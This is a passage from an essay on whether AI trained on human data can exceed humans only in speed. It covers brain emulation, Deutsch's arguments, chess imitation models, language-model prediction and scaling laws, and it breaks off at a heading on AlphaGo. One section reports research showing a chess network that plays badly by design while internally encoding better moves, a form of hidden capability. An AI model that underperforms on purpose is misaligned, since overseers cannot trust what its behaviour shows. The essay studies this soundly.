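The first human emulations might not be very fast. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that they would run at one to five times human speed and that each would need about 20,000 top AI chips. The model has to update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the chips must exchange results before the next update. At ten times human speed, each update would have to finish in 10 microseconds, but the calculation alone would take about 11. The estimate is rough and assumes current chips. Still, at Bostrom's million times human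 speed, each update would have to finish in a tenth of a nanosecond, the time light takes to travel three centimetres. Engineers would need a very small computer, or a way for distant parts of the model to exchange results less often.

### David Deutsch's case that humans lack nothing

Deutsch calls people universal explainers and argues from the universality of computation that no other mind could explain more. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argues that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything a physical object does, so artificial general intelligence must be possible. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, that the brain is itself a general-purpose computer, so "all hardware limitations on us boil down to speed and memory capacity". He argues that people can remove both limitations, because they can use the technology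 behind any faster machine to speed up their own thinking.

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that extraterrestrials might have brains adapted to concepts we could never grasp, just as apes cannot grasp quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that any such special hardware would still be a computer that exchanges signals with the rest of the brain. Engineers could build a device that sent the same signals and connect it to a person, who would then have the concept too.

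But if a person needs the device to have the concept, a person without it lacks an ability, and a machine with the device built in would exceed that person in more than speed.

Deutsch also told Patel that an ape could probably run a human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. If so, an ape's brain is nearly good enough as hardware but lacks the right program. The hardware argument would then apply almost equally well to apes, so it cannot show that humans have reached the top. That conclusion depends on Deutsch's claim about software, that there is no level above the human ability to create explanations.

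Patel tested that claim by asking about the roughly one in five American adults who could not do tasks like totaling a bank deposit slip in a literacy survey. Deutsch attributed their failure to culture and lack of interest rather than ability, and compared them to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but not enough to learn it. Patel answered that identical twins raised in different families tend to have very similar IQ scores, and Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured feature of their upbringing might be responsible. Deutsch could be right, but if lack of interest or an unknown cause can explain any failure, it is hard to see what evidence would count against him.

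A commenter under *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that a truly universal machine has infinite memory and accepts any program, whereas people have limited memories and cannot wipe and reload their brains. The limit on how much a person can hold in memory would then also limit which concepts they can entertain. The commenter adds that AIs are finite too, though their limits may be looser.

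The evolutionary argument leads to the same conclusion about a copied brain, but from the opposite belief, that humans lack a good deal and the copy would lack it too. Deutsch's argument applies to every AI that can create explanations, even one built without any human data, while the evolutionary argument applies only to machines that inherit our limits. A machine that taught itself something people could never understand would therefore refute Deutsch's argument but not the evolutionary one.

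### Running a program with pencil and paper

The time test raised a simpler argument for the speed-only thesis, that a person with pencil and paper can run any program. Alan Turing tried this in 1952 with his own chess program. He took about half an hour over each move and lost the game.

A modern language model would take longer. One that uses a trillion weights for each token needs about two trillion additions and multiplications per token. At ten seconds per operation, without sleep, a person would need more than 600,000 years to produce one token. Someone who gets one step in a thousand wrong also has almost no chance of completing 10,000 steps correctly. But if they did each step three times and took the majority answer, the error rate would fall to about three in a million, assuming the mistakes were independent. So the claim is true for an idealised person with unlimited time, and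 correcting human errors only adds to the time needed.

It is still a poor argument for the thesis, because somebody has to find the program first. It also proves too much, because if a computer can emulate a brain, a patient ten-year-old could in principle work through an emulation of Einstein's brain by hand, and we would have to conclude that Einstein was only faster than the child.

### What a millionfold speed-up is worth

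If the only way to solve a problem is to try every combination of yes-or-no choices, a copy that thinks a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices, because 2^20 is about a million. Someone who could handle 12 choices in a week could handle 32 in the same time at the higher speed. Deutsch acknowledged this limit when he told Patel that we could not solve many travelling salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a set of cities, within the age of the universe.

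Chess gives a similar result. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so a search that considers every legal move and every reply has to examine about 35^*d* positions to look *d* half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn). A millionfold speed-up adds log 1,000,000 / log 35, or about 3.9 half-moves, roughly two turns for each player.

A better method can gain more than that. Alpha-beta pruning, developed in the 1950s and 1960s, skips moves that cannot affect the decision. Once the program has found one reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to look at the other replies. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed in 1975 that a program which always tried the best moves first would examine only about 2 × 35^(*d*/2) positions to search *d* half-moves ahead, when *d* is even. At eight half-moves that is 3 million positions instead of 2.25 trillion, or about 750,000 times fewer, and the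 result of the search is the same. At twelve half-moves it is over 900 million times fewer. Real programs order their moves imperfectly and so skip fewer positions, but the reduction still grows with depth, while a faster computer speeds up the search by the same factor at every depth.

People invented alpha-beta pruning, so a defender of the speed-only thesis can say that a fast copy would invent such methods too, only sooner. How much sooner depends on how people find methods. If they had to try ideas blindly, a millionfold speed-up would again help very little. But a good idea in mathematics or programming usually makes the next one easier to find, so a fast copy that could learn might make a great deal of progress. It would still rely on a human sense of which ideas are worth trying.

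### Thought that waits for experiments

Kevin Kelly made a different objection to speed in his 2017 essay. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone. He argued that finding out how cells age requires experiments on real cells, and that thinking faster wouldn't make those experiments any shorter.

If a project consists half of thinking and half of waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thought makes it only twice as fast. If waiting takes up a tenth of the time, the project can become at most ten times as fast. Waiting would also slow the development of brain emulation itself. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that even a superintelligent AI would need at least six months, and more realistically over a year, to produce the first human emulation. Laboratory-grown neurons take one to three months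 to mature, and preparing a brain for scanning takes weeks.

The reply is that much intellectual work doesn't require laboratory experiments. Mathematicians and programmers can often test an idea by thinking or computing. In the sciences, a fast thinker could run many experiments in parallel, or replace some of them with computer simulations where the underlying physics is well known. Such simulations are often expensive at present. According to the same post, simulating a synapse in molecular detail to learn how it changes costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as measuring it, although better algorithms might reverse that.

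A good scientist can also learn more from each experiment by choosing it well. This may be the best answer to Kelly, but choosing well takes judgement, and running faster improves judgement only as much as thinking for longer does. So if a machine made very rapid progress in a science where experiments are slow, that would be some evidence that it had more than speed.

### When the copy is edited

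Engineers could change a brain running on a computer in ways that no surgeon could, such as adding neurons or enlarging its working memory. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives reasons to doubt that this would go well. Common sedatives stop people from forming memories normally, and a small variation in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. Making someone much more intelligent would be a far larger change, and nobody knows how to predict its effects. The same sensitivity makes even the first, unedited copies risky, because slight errors in the rules for how their synapses change might leave them confused or with a different personality.

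However, engineers could save the copy before each change, test the result and restore the old version if it was worse. Evolution could never go back in this way. It might be wrong, though, to treat a copied person like this.

The two arguments that AI built from human intelligence can exceed it only in speed lead to different predictions about an edited copy. Deutsch would say that a larger working memory is just more memory, and that the edited copy could explain nothing the original couldn't have explained with enough help. On the evolutionary view, the limits come from the way the brain is built, so rebuilding it might remove them. The argument that copies inherit human limits therefore gives no reason to think a redesigned copy would exceed humans only in speed.

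One could answer that a redesigned copy is no longer a copy, which is correct by the definition Zanichelli and colleagues use, because an emulation has to reproduce the original's internal causes. The boundary isn't sharp, though. A person's brain also changes when they learn to read, and an unedited copy that lived through a thousand subjective years might end up very unlike the original. The answer also supports the speed-only thesis only for exact copies. A redesigned copy would still have got most of its abilities from a human, so if it could work out things that the original never could, the thesis would be false.

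## Chess models that imitate human players

A program that imitates people may avoid some of the limits that a copied brain would inherit. Chess is well suited to studying the limits that remain, because websites hold records of billions of human games, regular players have ratings, and chess engines, which are far stronger than any person, can evaluate each move.

### Maia and the prediction of human mistakes

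Most chess programs look for the best move, but Maia predicts the move a person of a given rating would make, even if it is a mistake. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained nine versions of it on games from Lichess, a free chess website. Each version learned from 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. The network receives the position and the last twelve half-moves, and assigns a probability to every possible move. Maia plays the most probable one without looking ahead.

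Maia chose the same move as the human 46 to 53 per cent of the time, and each version did best with players near its own rating. The conventional engine Stockfish, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited to various search depths, matched only 33 to 41 per cent of human moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a successor, Maia-3, matches 57.1 per cent on a test where the original Maia matches 51.6 per cent.

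The comparison with Stockfish is some evidence that people differ from engines in more than speed. If weak players were just slow engines, Stockfish should play more like them when it searches less. But at every depth, it matched players rated 1900 more often than players rated 1100. Weak players probably also judge positions differently, and Maia has to learn their judgement.

Maia also learns human players' mistakes. *Introducing Maia* (Maia Chess, 2020) reports that even when a player made a terrible blunder, such as losing the queen for nothing, Maia predicted the exact move about a quarter of the time. A random guess among 35 legal moves would be right about 3 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that there is such a thing as "1100-rated style", although they had thought that weak players might just mix good moves with random slips, which no program could predict.

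Yet each version of Maia plays better than the players it learned from. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing the 1100 version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players. The members average out one another's odd mistakes, but the committee still makes many human-like blunders.

### Playing better than every player in the data

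Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Transcendence*. They use the word "transcendence" for a case in which an imitative model performs better than every source of its training data. They made three datasets from Lichess games played between January and October 2023, with maximum player ratings of 1000, 1300 and 1500. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, with 50 million weights on each dataset. The network received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. It never received the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. The strings included the result of the game, but training did not reward the network for winning.

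A model like this produces probabilities, and a program still has to choose a move from them. Temperature is a number that controls the choice. If the model gives option *i* the probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, then at temperature *T* the program picks it with probability

*p*<sub>i</sub>^(1/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> *p*<sub>j</sub>^(1/*T*).

At temperature 1, the program picks each move with the probability the model gives it. Suppose the model gives three possible moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At temperature 0.5, the most likely move's probability rises to about 0.66, and at 0.1 it is over 0.99. At 0.001, the lowest temperature in the experiment, the program almost always picks the most likely move.

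Each model played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. At temperature 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the first. By the Elo formula, even a player rated 1450 would score about 93 per cent on average against the best player in the 1000 dataset. These two models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, and the model with a cap of 1500 never exceeded its cap. The ratings are indirect, because the researchers had estimated Stockfish's ratings from its games against Maia, but the uncertainty is only tens of points, much less than the amount by which the 1000 model exceeded its cap.

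Most of the improvement came from a few important positions. In games against the weakest level of Stockfish, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder. Lowering the temperature also increased how often the model chose Stockfish's preferred move, from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent.

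The gain didn't come from faster hardware or a deeper search, since the network does the same calculation at every temperature. But it is still consistent with the speed-only thesis, because a player rated 1000 would also blunder less with a day for each move instead of a few seconds. The model played better than the people whose games it learned from, but many other people play better than 1500. Zhang and colleagues say their result offers no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not devise.

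### Why a vote can beat the best voter

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that imitates its sources exactly cannot outperform the best of them if every source is equally likely to supply the move in any given position. The model's average score at temperature 1 is then the average of the sources' scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them. At a low temperature, the model instead favors the moves that are most likely across all the sources combined. They prove that the model outperforms its best source at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing the likeliest move would do so. The proof assumes unlimited data and a network that can fit any set of probabilities.

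Suppose three players each choose between two moves in many positions. Each player is right in 60 per cent of the positions, and their errors are independent, so one player's mistake doesn't make the others any more or less likely to be wrong. All three are right in 0.6^3, or 21.6 per cent, of the positions, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6^2 × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. With eleven such players it is right about 75 per cent of the time, and with 101 about 98 per cent. The Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem of this kind in 1785, with juries in mind.

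A model that learned perfectly from the three players would assign a probability of two thirds to any move that two of them chose. It would be right 60 per cent of the time at temperature 1, like each player, and 64.8 per cent of the time at a very low temperature.

When there are more than two options, a model can choose correctly even if the players it learns from are wrong most of the time. Suppose one player finds the right move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise makes mistake A, while another finds it 40 per cent of the time and otherwise makes mistake B. A model trained equally on both gives the right move a probability of 40 per cent and each mistake 30 per cent. At a very low temperature, it almost always plays the most probable move, which is the right one.

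### Mistakes that everyone makes

A majority vote helps only if players make different mistakes. If they all go wrong in the same 40 per cent of positions, a majority of a thousand players is right 60 per cent of the time, the same as each player alone. A low temperature can also make play worse. If 60 of every 100 players choose a tempting but wrong move, a model that imitates them plays it 60 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and always plays it at a very low temperature.

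In one position, a pawn advance to b6 threatens the opponent's queen but throws away most of White's advantage, while a pawn capture on a6 keeps it. Maia Chess reports that the versions of Maia for ratings from 1100 to 1400 all predicted the advance, and the versions from 1500 up predicted the capture. Mistakes also cluster in particular positions. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether more than a tenth of the players who had faced a common position had blundered in it. The network was right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

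Zhang and colleagues explain the failure of their 1500 model in a similar way. They suggest that a player rated 1000 can be seen as a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player is not a 2000 player with random errors. To check this, they measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions, and found less variety in the datasets with higher rating caps. This supports their explanation, but they had only three datasets, and the common positions came mostly from openings and endgames. A small network that never receives the board may also be unable to play much better than 1500, whatever its data. This is hard to rule out because the other two models stopped at about that rating.

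Stronger players avoid the b6 mistake, so it is not a limit of the human mind, and adding their games to the data would correct it. An evolved limit would be harder to remove. If something about human attention made every player overlook the same kind of move, even a varied collection of human games would not contain a majority for the right move. A low temperature would then make the model overlook it more reliably than people do.

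But people who share a limit don't always make the same mistakes. All players have a small working memory, yet two who lose track of a long calculation may go wrong in different places, and a vote can then remove both errors. If the calculation is so long that everyone guesses, the vote is no better than a guess. The argument that imitators inherit evolved limits is therefore strongest for biases, which push people in the same direction, and weaker for limits of memory and concentration.

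### What a model encodes when it plays badly

An imitator may also contain information that its moves don't show. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a single network that takes the player's rating as an input. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when given a low rating and finds the best move when given a high one. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The probes were right about 96 per cent of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating.

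When Maia-2 imitates a weak player, it still seems to detect threats that the player ignores. To test whether this information could support better moves, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer, separately for each concept. On new positions involving the same concept, with the rating input set below 1200, the network chose the best move 82.8 per cent of the time, up from 14.4 per cent before the retraining.

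The model must have had some of the necessary information before it was retrained. In another experiment, the researchers left the weights unchanged and amplified internal features associated with the relevant concepts, which raised the figure to 42.7 per cent. Amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3 per cent.

That information still came from people. Maia-2 learned from players at many levels, and the researchers had selected positions where it could already find the best move at its highest skill setting. The experiment suggests that a model's imitation of mistakes can hide what it has learned from better players, but it does not provide evidence that the model learned anything those players didn't know. A similar test on a network trained only on weak players' games would be more informative.

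### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call voting "skill denoising" and add two other ways for an imitator to surpass its sources, skill selection and skill generalisation. They tested all three with an artificial world of about 25,000 fictional people, places and other entities, connected by 54,500 facts. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs about the world, wrote short texts about it, and a small language model learned to predict the texts. Because the world was fictional, the model could learn the facts only from these texts.

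Skill denoising requires sources that cover the same subjects and make independent errors. In one experiment, each of 100 experts knew 20 per cent of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. The model still answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at low temperature, because experts who knew a fact agreed on it while the false answers were scattered. At temperature 1, it did about as well as a single expert.

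Skill selection requires people to write more about what they know than about what they don't. It can work even at temperature 1. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 50 per cent in the other's, an average of 70 per cent. If the specialist writes 90 per cent of the texts in each field, an exact imitator is right 86 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two sources, this kind of transcendence requires that the better source on a question, on average, write more about it. In their experiments, experts who each knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts could together produce a nearly perfect model if there were enough of them and they kept mostly to their own subjects.

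This partly solves the problem of shared mistakes. Most people may have the same misconception about a point of law, but if lawyers write most of the texts about it, the model can still learn the right answer. Specialist writing doesn't help when the specialists make the same mistake.

Skill generalisation means answering questions that none of the sources could answer. One expert might know who wrote a film and another which award that writer won, while neither knows which award the film's writer won. Abreu and colleagues gave a language model single facts from all the experts, along with 80,000 examples that each combined two facts known to the same expert. They then asked it questions that required combining facts from different experts. The model answered 34 per cent correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a shortcut based on simple statistics. Rephrasing the texts in more varied ways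 raised its score to 37 per cent. When the model could write down the intermediate step, such as the writer's name, it answered more than 60 per cent correctly.

They explain generalisation by a preference for simple solutions. A network could memorise every combined fact separately, or store the single facts and learn one rule for combining them. The rule is the simpler solution once the number of combined facts exceeds the number of single facts plus a fixed amount for learning the rule. There were 80,000 combined facts and at most 54,500 single ones, so a learner that always found the simplest solution would probably have learned the rule. The network's score of 34 per cent suggests that it learned the rule only partly.

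Variety in the training examples seems to matter for other kinds of models too. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that when image generators had to combine skills in new ways, the number of different combinations in their training data mattered more than the amount of data.

### Skills that nobody in the data had

Abreu and colleagues write that their framework does not capture skill discovery, which means acquiring a skill that is neither in the training data nor a combination of skills in it. In all three ways they do describe, the model uses abilities and knowledge that its sources collectively had. A group of people with enough time could do the same by voting, asking the right specialist or pooling their knowledge. These results refute the view that an imitator can never be better than the people it imitates, but they are consistent with the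 speed-only thesis.

Combining what people already know can produce something new to everyone. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described changes in the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation to the fingers. Other papers reported that fish oil had roughly the opposite effects on blood. Hardly anyone had connected the two groups of papers. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later found that it helped some patients.

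A model that made such connections across all of science might discover a great deal, but its advantage could still be one of speed, since Swanson made his by reading. In chess, skill discovery might mean that an imitator evaluated positions by a principle that none of the players in its data had used, even in part, and won because of it. Neither Maia nor the models that Zhang and colleagues trained provide an example.

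## Language models that predict human text

The models behind chatbots first learn from human writing, much as Maia learned from human moves. Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that such a model isn't necessarily limited to matching the people it learned from and removing their scattered errors, because predicting what people write can be much harder than writing it.

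### Prediction and imitation

Next-token training scores a language model on prediction, which means giving a high probability to what a person actually wrote. Imitation is the different task of producing something that a person might plausibly have written, and a language model does this only when a program uses its probabilities to generate new text.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. Suppose a line reads "2627, 37, 71", and each number is one token. The writer of the line chose 37 and 71 and multiplied them, and an imitator could do the same with any two primes. But a predictor gets 2627 first and has to work out the primes from it. If it can't factor and spreads its probability evenly over the 21 two-digit primes, its penalty for 37 is −log(1/21), or about 3.0. If it can factor 2627, it can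 give 37 nearly all the probability, and the penalty is close to zero. Training therefore rewards an ability that the writer didn't need. An ordinary computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for it to recover them from the product.

Factoring is only a matter of speed under the time test, since a patient person could try one possible factor after another. Another of Yudkowsky's examples is the results section of a scientific paper. The scientists wrote down what happened in their experiment, but a perfect predictor would have to foresee it. More time to think would help a person do this only if existing knowledge contained enough clues.

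In a reply under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky explained that he was answering people who think nothing pushes a model to learn abilities that the writers of its training text lack. His answer is convincing, because better predictions still lower the penalty after a model has passed the human level. But a commenter correctly objected that the argument doesn't show that a real network, with a realistic size and amount of data, could ever predict that well. For example, a network trained on a million lines of 600-digit products would almost certainly still be unable to factor them.

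### People and models at guessing the next token

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with models that are now very old. On a website built for the study, players guessed each token of a random passage from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, before it was revealed. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 per cent of the time. GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time on the same collection. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million weights, was more accurate than every player.

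Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took them about five hours, and scored between 26 and 32 per cent. Unfamiliarity with tokens probably explains part of the gap, because it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens.

Models learn to assign probabilities, so the researchers also tried to measure how well people do this. They used perplexity, which converts the average penalty into a number of equally likely options. A perplexity of 10 means that the predictor is as uncertain as someone choosing blindly among ten tokens. Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so 54 people judged pairs. Each pair contained the true next token and one that a small version of GPT-2 had generated. People rated how likely a given token was to be the true one, choosing from eleven probabilities between 1 and 99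 per cent. They again did worse than the small models. This result is weaker, because many people are bad at stating probabilities and some participants found the scoring hard to understand.

The same people could write much more coherently than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including those that differ only in ways no reader would care about. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have predicted better because they store more general knowledge than people do, and that they might still be poor at planning.

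The players who practised for five hours had about 36 seconds per guess, far longer than a model takes, so haste doesn't explain their scores. But the time test would also allow them centuries to count words in a library, and they might then match the model. The experiment shows that a model can be better than people at the task it was trained on and still be worse at the tasks they care about.

### Predicting the results of neuroscience experiments

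Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, ran a test closer to Yudkowsky's example of the scientific paper. They collected abstracts from the 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists then changed the main result of each, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases", but left the background and methods alone. The task in this test, called BrainBench, was to pick the original abstract from each of 200 pairs.

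The 171 neuroscientists who took part were right 63.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Counting only the answers of people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise for a question raised the human score to 66.2 per cent. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4 per cent. The researchers calculated each model's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, for both versions and counted the one with lower perplexity as the model's choice.

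The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. They also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers that excluded the test items, and it too beat the experts. The models' accuracy fell sharply when they received only the sentences containing the result, so they must have relied on the rest of the abstract as well, and not just on signs of clumsy editing. The test still isn't a pure forecast, because scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and their opening sentences may hint at it. The human experts could read the same hints, but a model may be better at picking them up.

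The models also seem to reach their answers differently from people. The correlation in question difficulty was only 0.15 between people and a model, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025), small models trained from scratch on two decades of neuroscience papers rivalled or exceeded the experts, whether the text ran forwards or backwards. It is hard to imagine a person learning neuroscience from reversed text. These models probably rely on many weak statistical connections rather than on thinking through each experiment.

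Speed and memory might still explain the whole advantage. Luo and colleagues write that nobody could read the relevant literature in a lifetime. That may be true of the whole literature, but a person could read the papers they used to give one model extra training, which raised its score by 3 per cent. Those papers came to 1.3 billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, someone reading for eight hours every day would finish in about 22 years. Remembering it all and noticing how thousands of noisy findings fit together would be harder. A person with centuries and good notes might manage this, but nobody can test it.

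### Later tests of scientific prediction

A language model has also beaten experts at predicting results in their own field. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) compared a specially trained model with human experts at judging which of two AI research ideas would work better. On 45 pairs of ideas about language processing, the model was right 64.4 per cent of the time and the experts 48.9 per cent. Each human answer combined the judgements of five experts, who together spent more than 45 minutes on it. The model got only seven more pairs right, so chance could account for much of the difference.

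Questions with more possible answers have been harder. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some require a number or a free-form answer. Models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer ones have since replaced, scored between 14 and 26 per cent, and human experts scored about 20 per cent. But the experts were much better at judging which questions they could answer. Their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80 per cent on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent.

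Luo and colleagues had found the opposite, that models were more often right when more confident. They measured confidence from the models' probabilities, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their own predictions. A model may therefore contain information about its own reliability that it can't report, although the two tests differ in many other ways.

Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, tested newer models that could search the web, write programs and run calculations for up to eight hours. The models had to rank experiments by their outcome, such as 13 chemical additives by the yield each would give. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. On 100 tasks based on published studies, the best score was 0.478. On 16 tasks based on unpublished experiments, which no model could have memorised, 12 of the 13 systems did significantly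 better than chance.

Running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting typically took 4.8 times as long as at the medium setting but didn't raise its score. The systems' predictions also correlated more with one another (0.52 on average) than with the measurements (0.33). The systems often relied on the same simple assumptions, or calculated something convenient that had little effect on the outcome. This resembles the chess positions in which taking a vote doesn't help because most weak players choose the same bad move. To predict experiments better, these systems seem to need better judgement more than extra time.

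### The scaling law and its floor

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and measured their loss, which is the average penalty per token. They found that a simple formula fitted the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*.

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights in the network and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. The term *A*/*N*^*a* is the part of the loss that comes from the network's limited size, and *B*/*D*^*b* is the part that comes from limited data. *E* is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to the measurements and estimated *E* at 1.69, *A* at 406, *a* at 0.34, *B* at 411 and *b* at 0.28.

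For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times as many weights and ten times as much data, the second and third terms fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81. Each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by less.

The floor *E* is an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is. If a text recorded the tosses of a fair coin, no predictor, however intelligent, could have an average penalty below log 2 (about 0.69) per toss. Ordinary writing is partly unpredictable in the same way, because an author could have chosen another word or name.

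People predict text worse than quite small models do, so their error is well above *E*, and a model passes the human level early in its progress towards *E*. The value of *E* is also only an extrapolation. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024, using data recovered from one of the original graphs, and got about 1.82. *E* may also include patterns that networks of this kind can't learn. For example, the factors of a 600-digit product aren't random, but existing models can't predict them any better than if they were.

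A lower loss doesn't by itself show which abilities a model has gained, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires a certain kind of reasoning, and learning it cuts the model's loss on those tokens from 4.6 to nearly zero. The average loss then falls by less than 0.0005. Better guesses about punctuation and common phrases could lower it much more. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) states that models improve predictably as developers spend more on them, but that many important behaviours appear unpredictably. So even someone who knew exactly how far the loss would fall couldn't tell from that when a model would begin to predict the results of experiments.

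### The limit of what some human could write

Even if training produced a predictor with superhuman abilities, people would still need a way to use those abilities. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that having a model predict humans can elicit no more than some conceivable human or group of humans could produce.

They illustrate the difficulty with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. When they asked it to continue a document titled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. This was a reasonable prediction, since a document with that title probably wouldn't contain one. When they changed the title so that the document seemed to come from a respected research group, the model at least appeared to attempt a solution. A predictor uses the prompt as evidence about what kind of text it is continuing, then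 predicts what would come next. If nobody could have written a superhuman solution, a good predictor won't write one either, even if it is able to.

Hubinger and colleagues put the limit quite high, at whatever a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in, say, five years. A model prompted for work beyond that would have to predict what an AI would write, which they consider unsafe because that AI might be dangerous. The limit therefore applies to what people can safely get from a model by having it predict humans, and the model itself may contain more knowledge.

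A system that stayed below this ceiling would fit the speed-only thesis closely. It might do five years of a team's work in an hour, but the team could have done that work too.

### Students who surpass their teachers

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that students can surpass their teachers. A model might learn general reasoning skills from people and then apply them faster and with fewer mistakes. A student can also use a teacher's techniques in a new way and reach ideas the teacher never had. This is a better reason to expect AI to exceed people in more than speed, although human students do it too.

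The supplement's main example is the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of Mars for years without discovering the laws of its motion. A model trained only on texts written by 1601 would predict each entry in Brahe's journal better if it inferred those laws, so training would favour any part of the network that helped it do so.

But a network can predict positions well without finding the law behind them. The supplement concedes that current models are "not quite there yet" and mentions research on models trained on orbits. In one such study, from 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that a network could predict planets' paths accurately. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, it didn't apply Newton's law of gravity.

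The supplement and Hubinger and colleagues agree that a model trained to predict people could become more capable than they are, but they differ over how much of that ability would appear in what it writes. The case of Mars suggests a partial way around the human limit on its writing. Brahe could record the planet's correct position because he looked at the sky, so a prompt for next month's journal entry asks for something a human could have written. A good enough model would predict that position correctly, revealing knowledge that nobody in 1601 had. If the prompt instead asked for a treatise explaining the orbit of Mars, the model should predict what an astronomer of 1601 would have written, including the mistakes.

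To find out whether this happens, researchers could train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it about experiments done later. They would ask for the recorded result in some prompts and for an expert's forecast in others. If the predicted results were more accurate than the predicted forecasts, the model would have information that it doesn't use when it imitates experts. The researchers could also give the same questions to a panel of scientists with a good library and a year to work, to measure how much of the model's advantage was speed. Like Vafa and colleagues, they could then test the model's understanding of the subject by checking whether it applied what it had learned to a different kind of problem.

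BrainBench comes closest to this so far, because it used the probabilities that models assigned to written results instead of prompting the models for a judgment. The original models did better than versions that developers had tuned for conversation. The tuning may have hidden some of what the models had learned, or it may only have made their probabilities less accurate. Most current models are also trained with reinforcement learning after their training on text, so a clean test would need a model without it.

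## Go and chess programs that learn by playing themselves

A program that learns from its own games needs only the rules and a way to tell who won, so it doesn't have to predict what people would do. DeepMind's programs for the board game Go are a good test of the claim that AI built from human intelligence can exceed it only in speed, because several of them started from human games while AlphaGo Zero did not, and because the company measured how well AlphaGo Zero played with its search switched off.

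### AlphaGo and its human games

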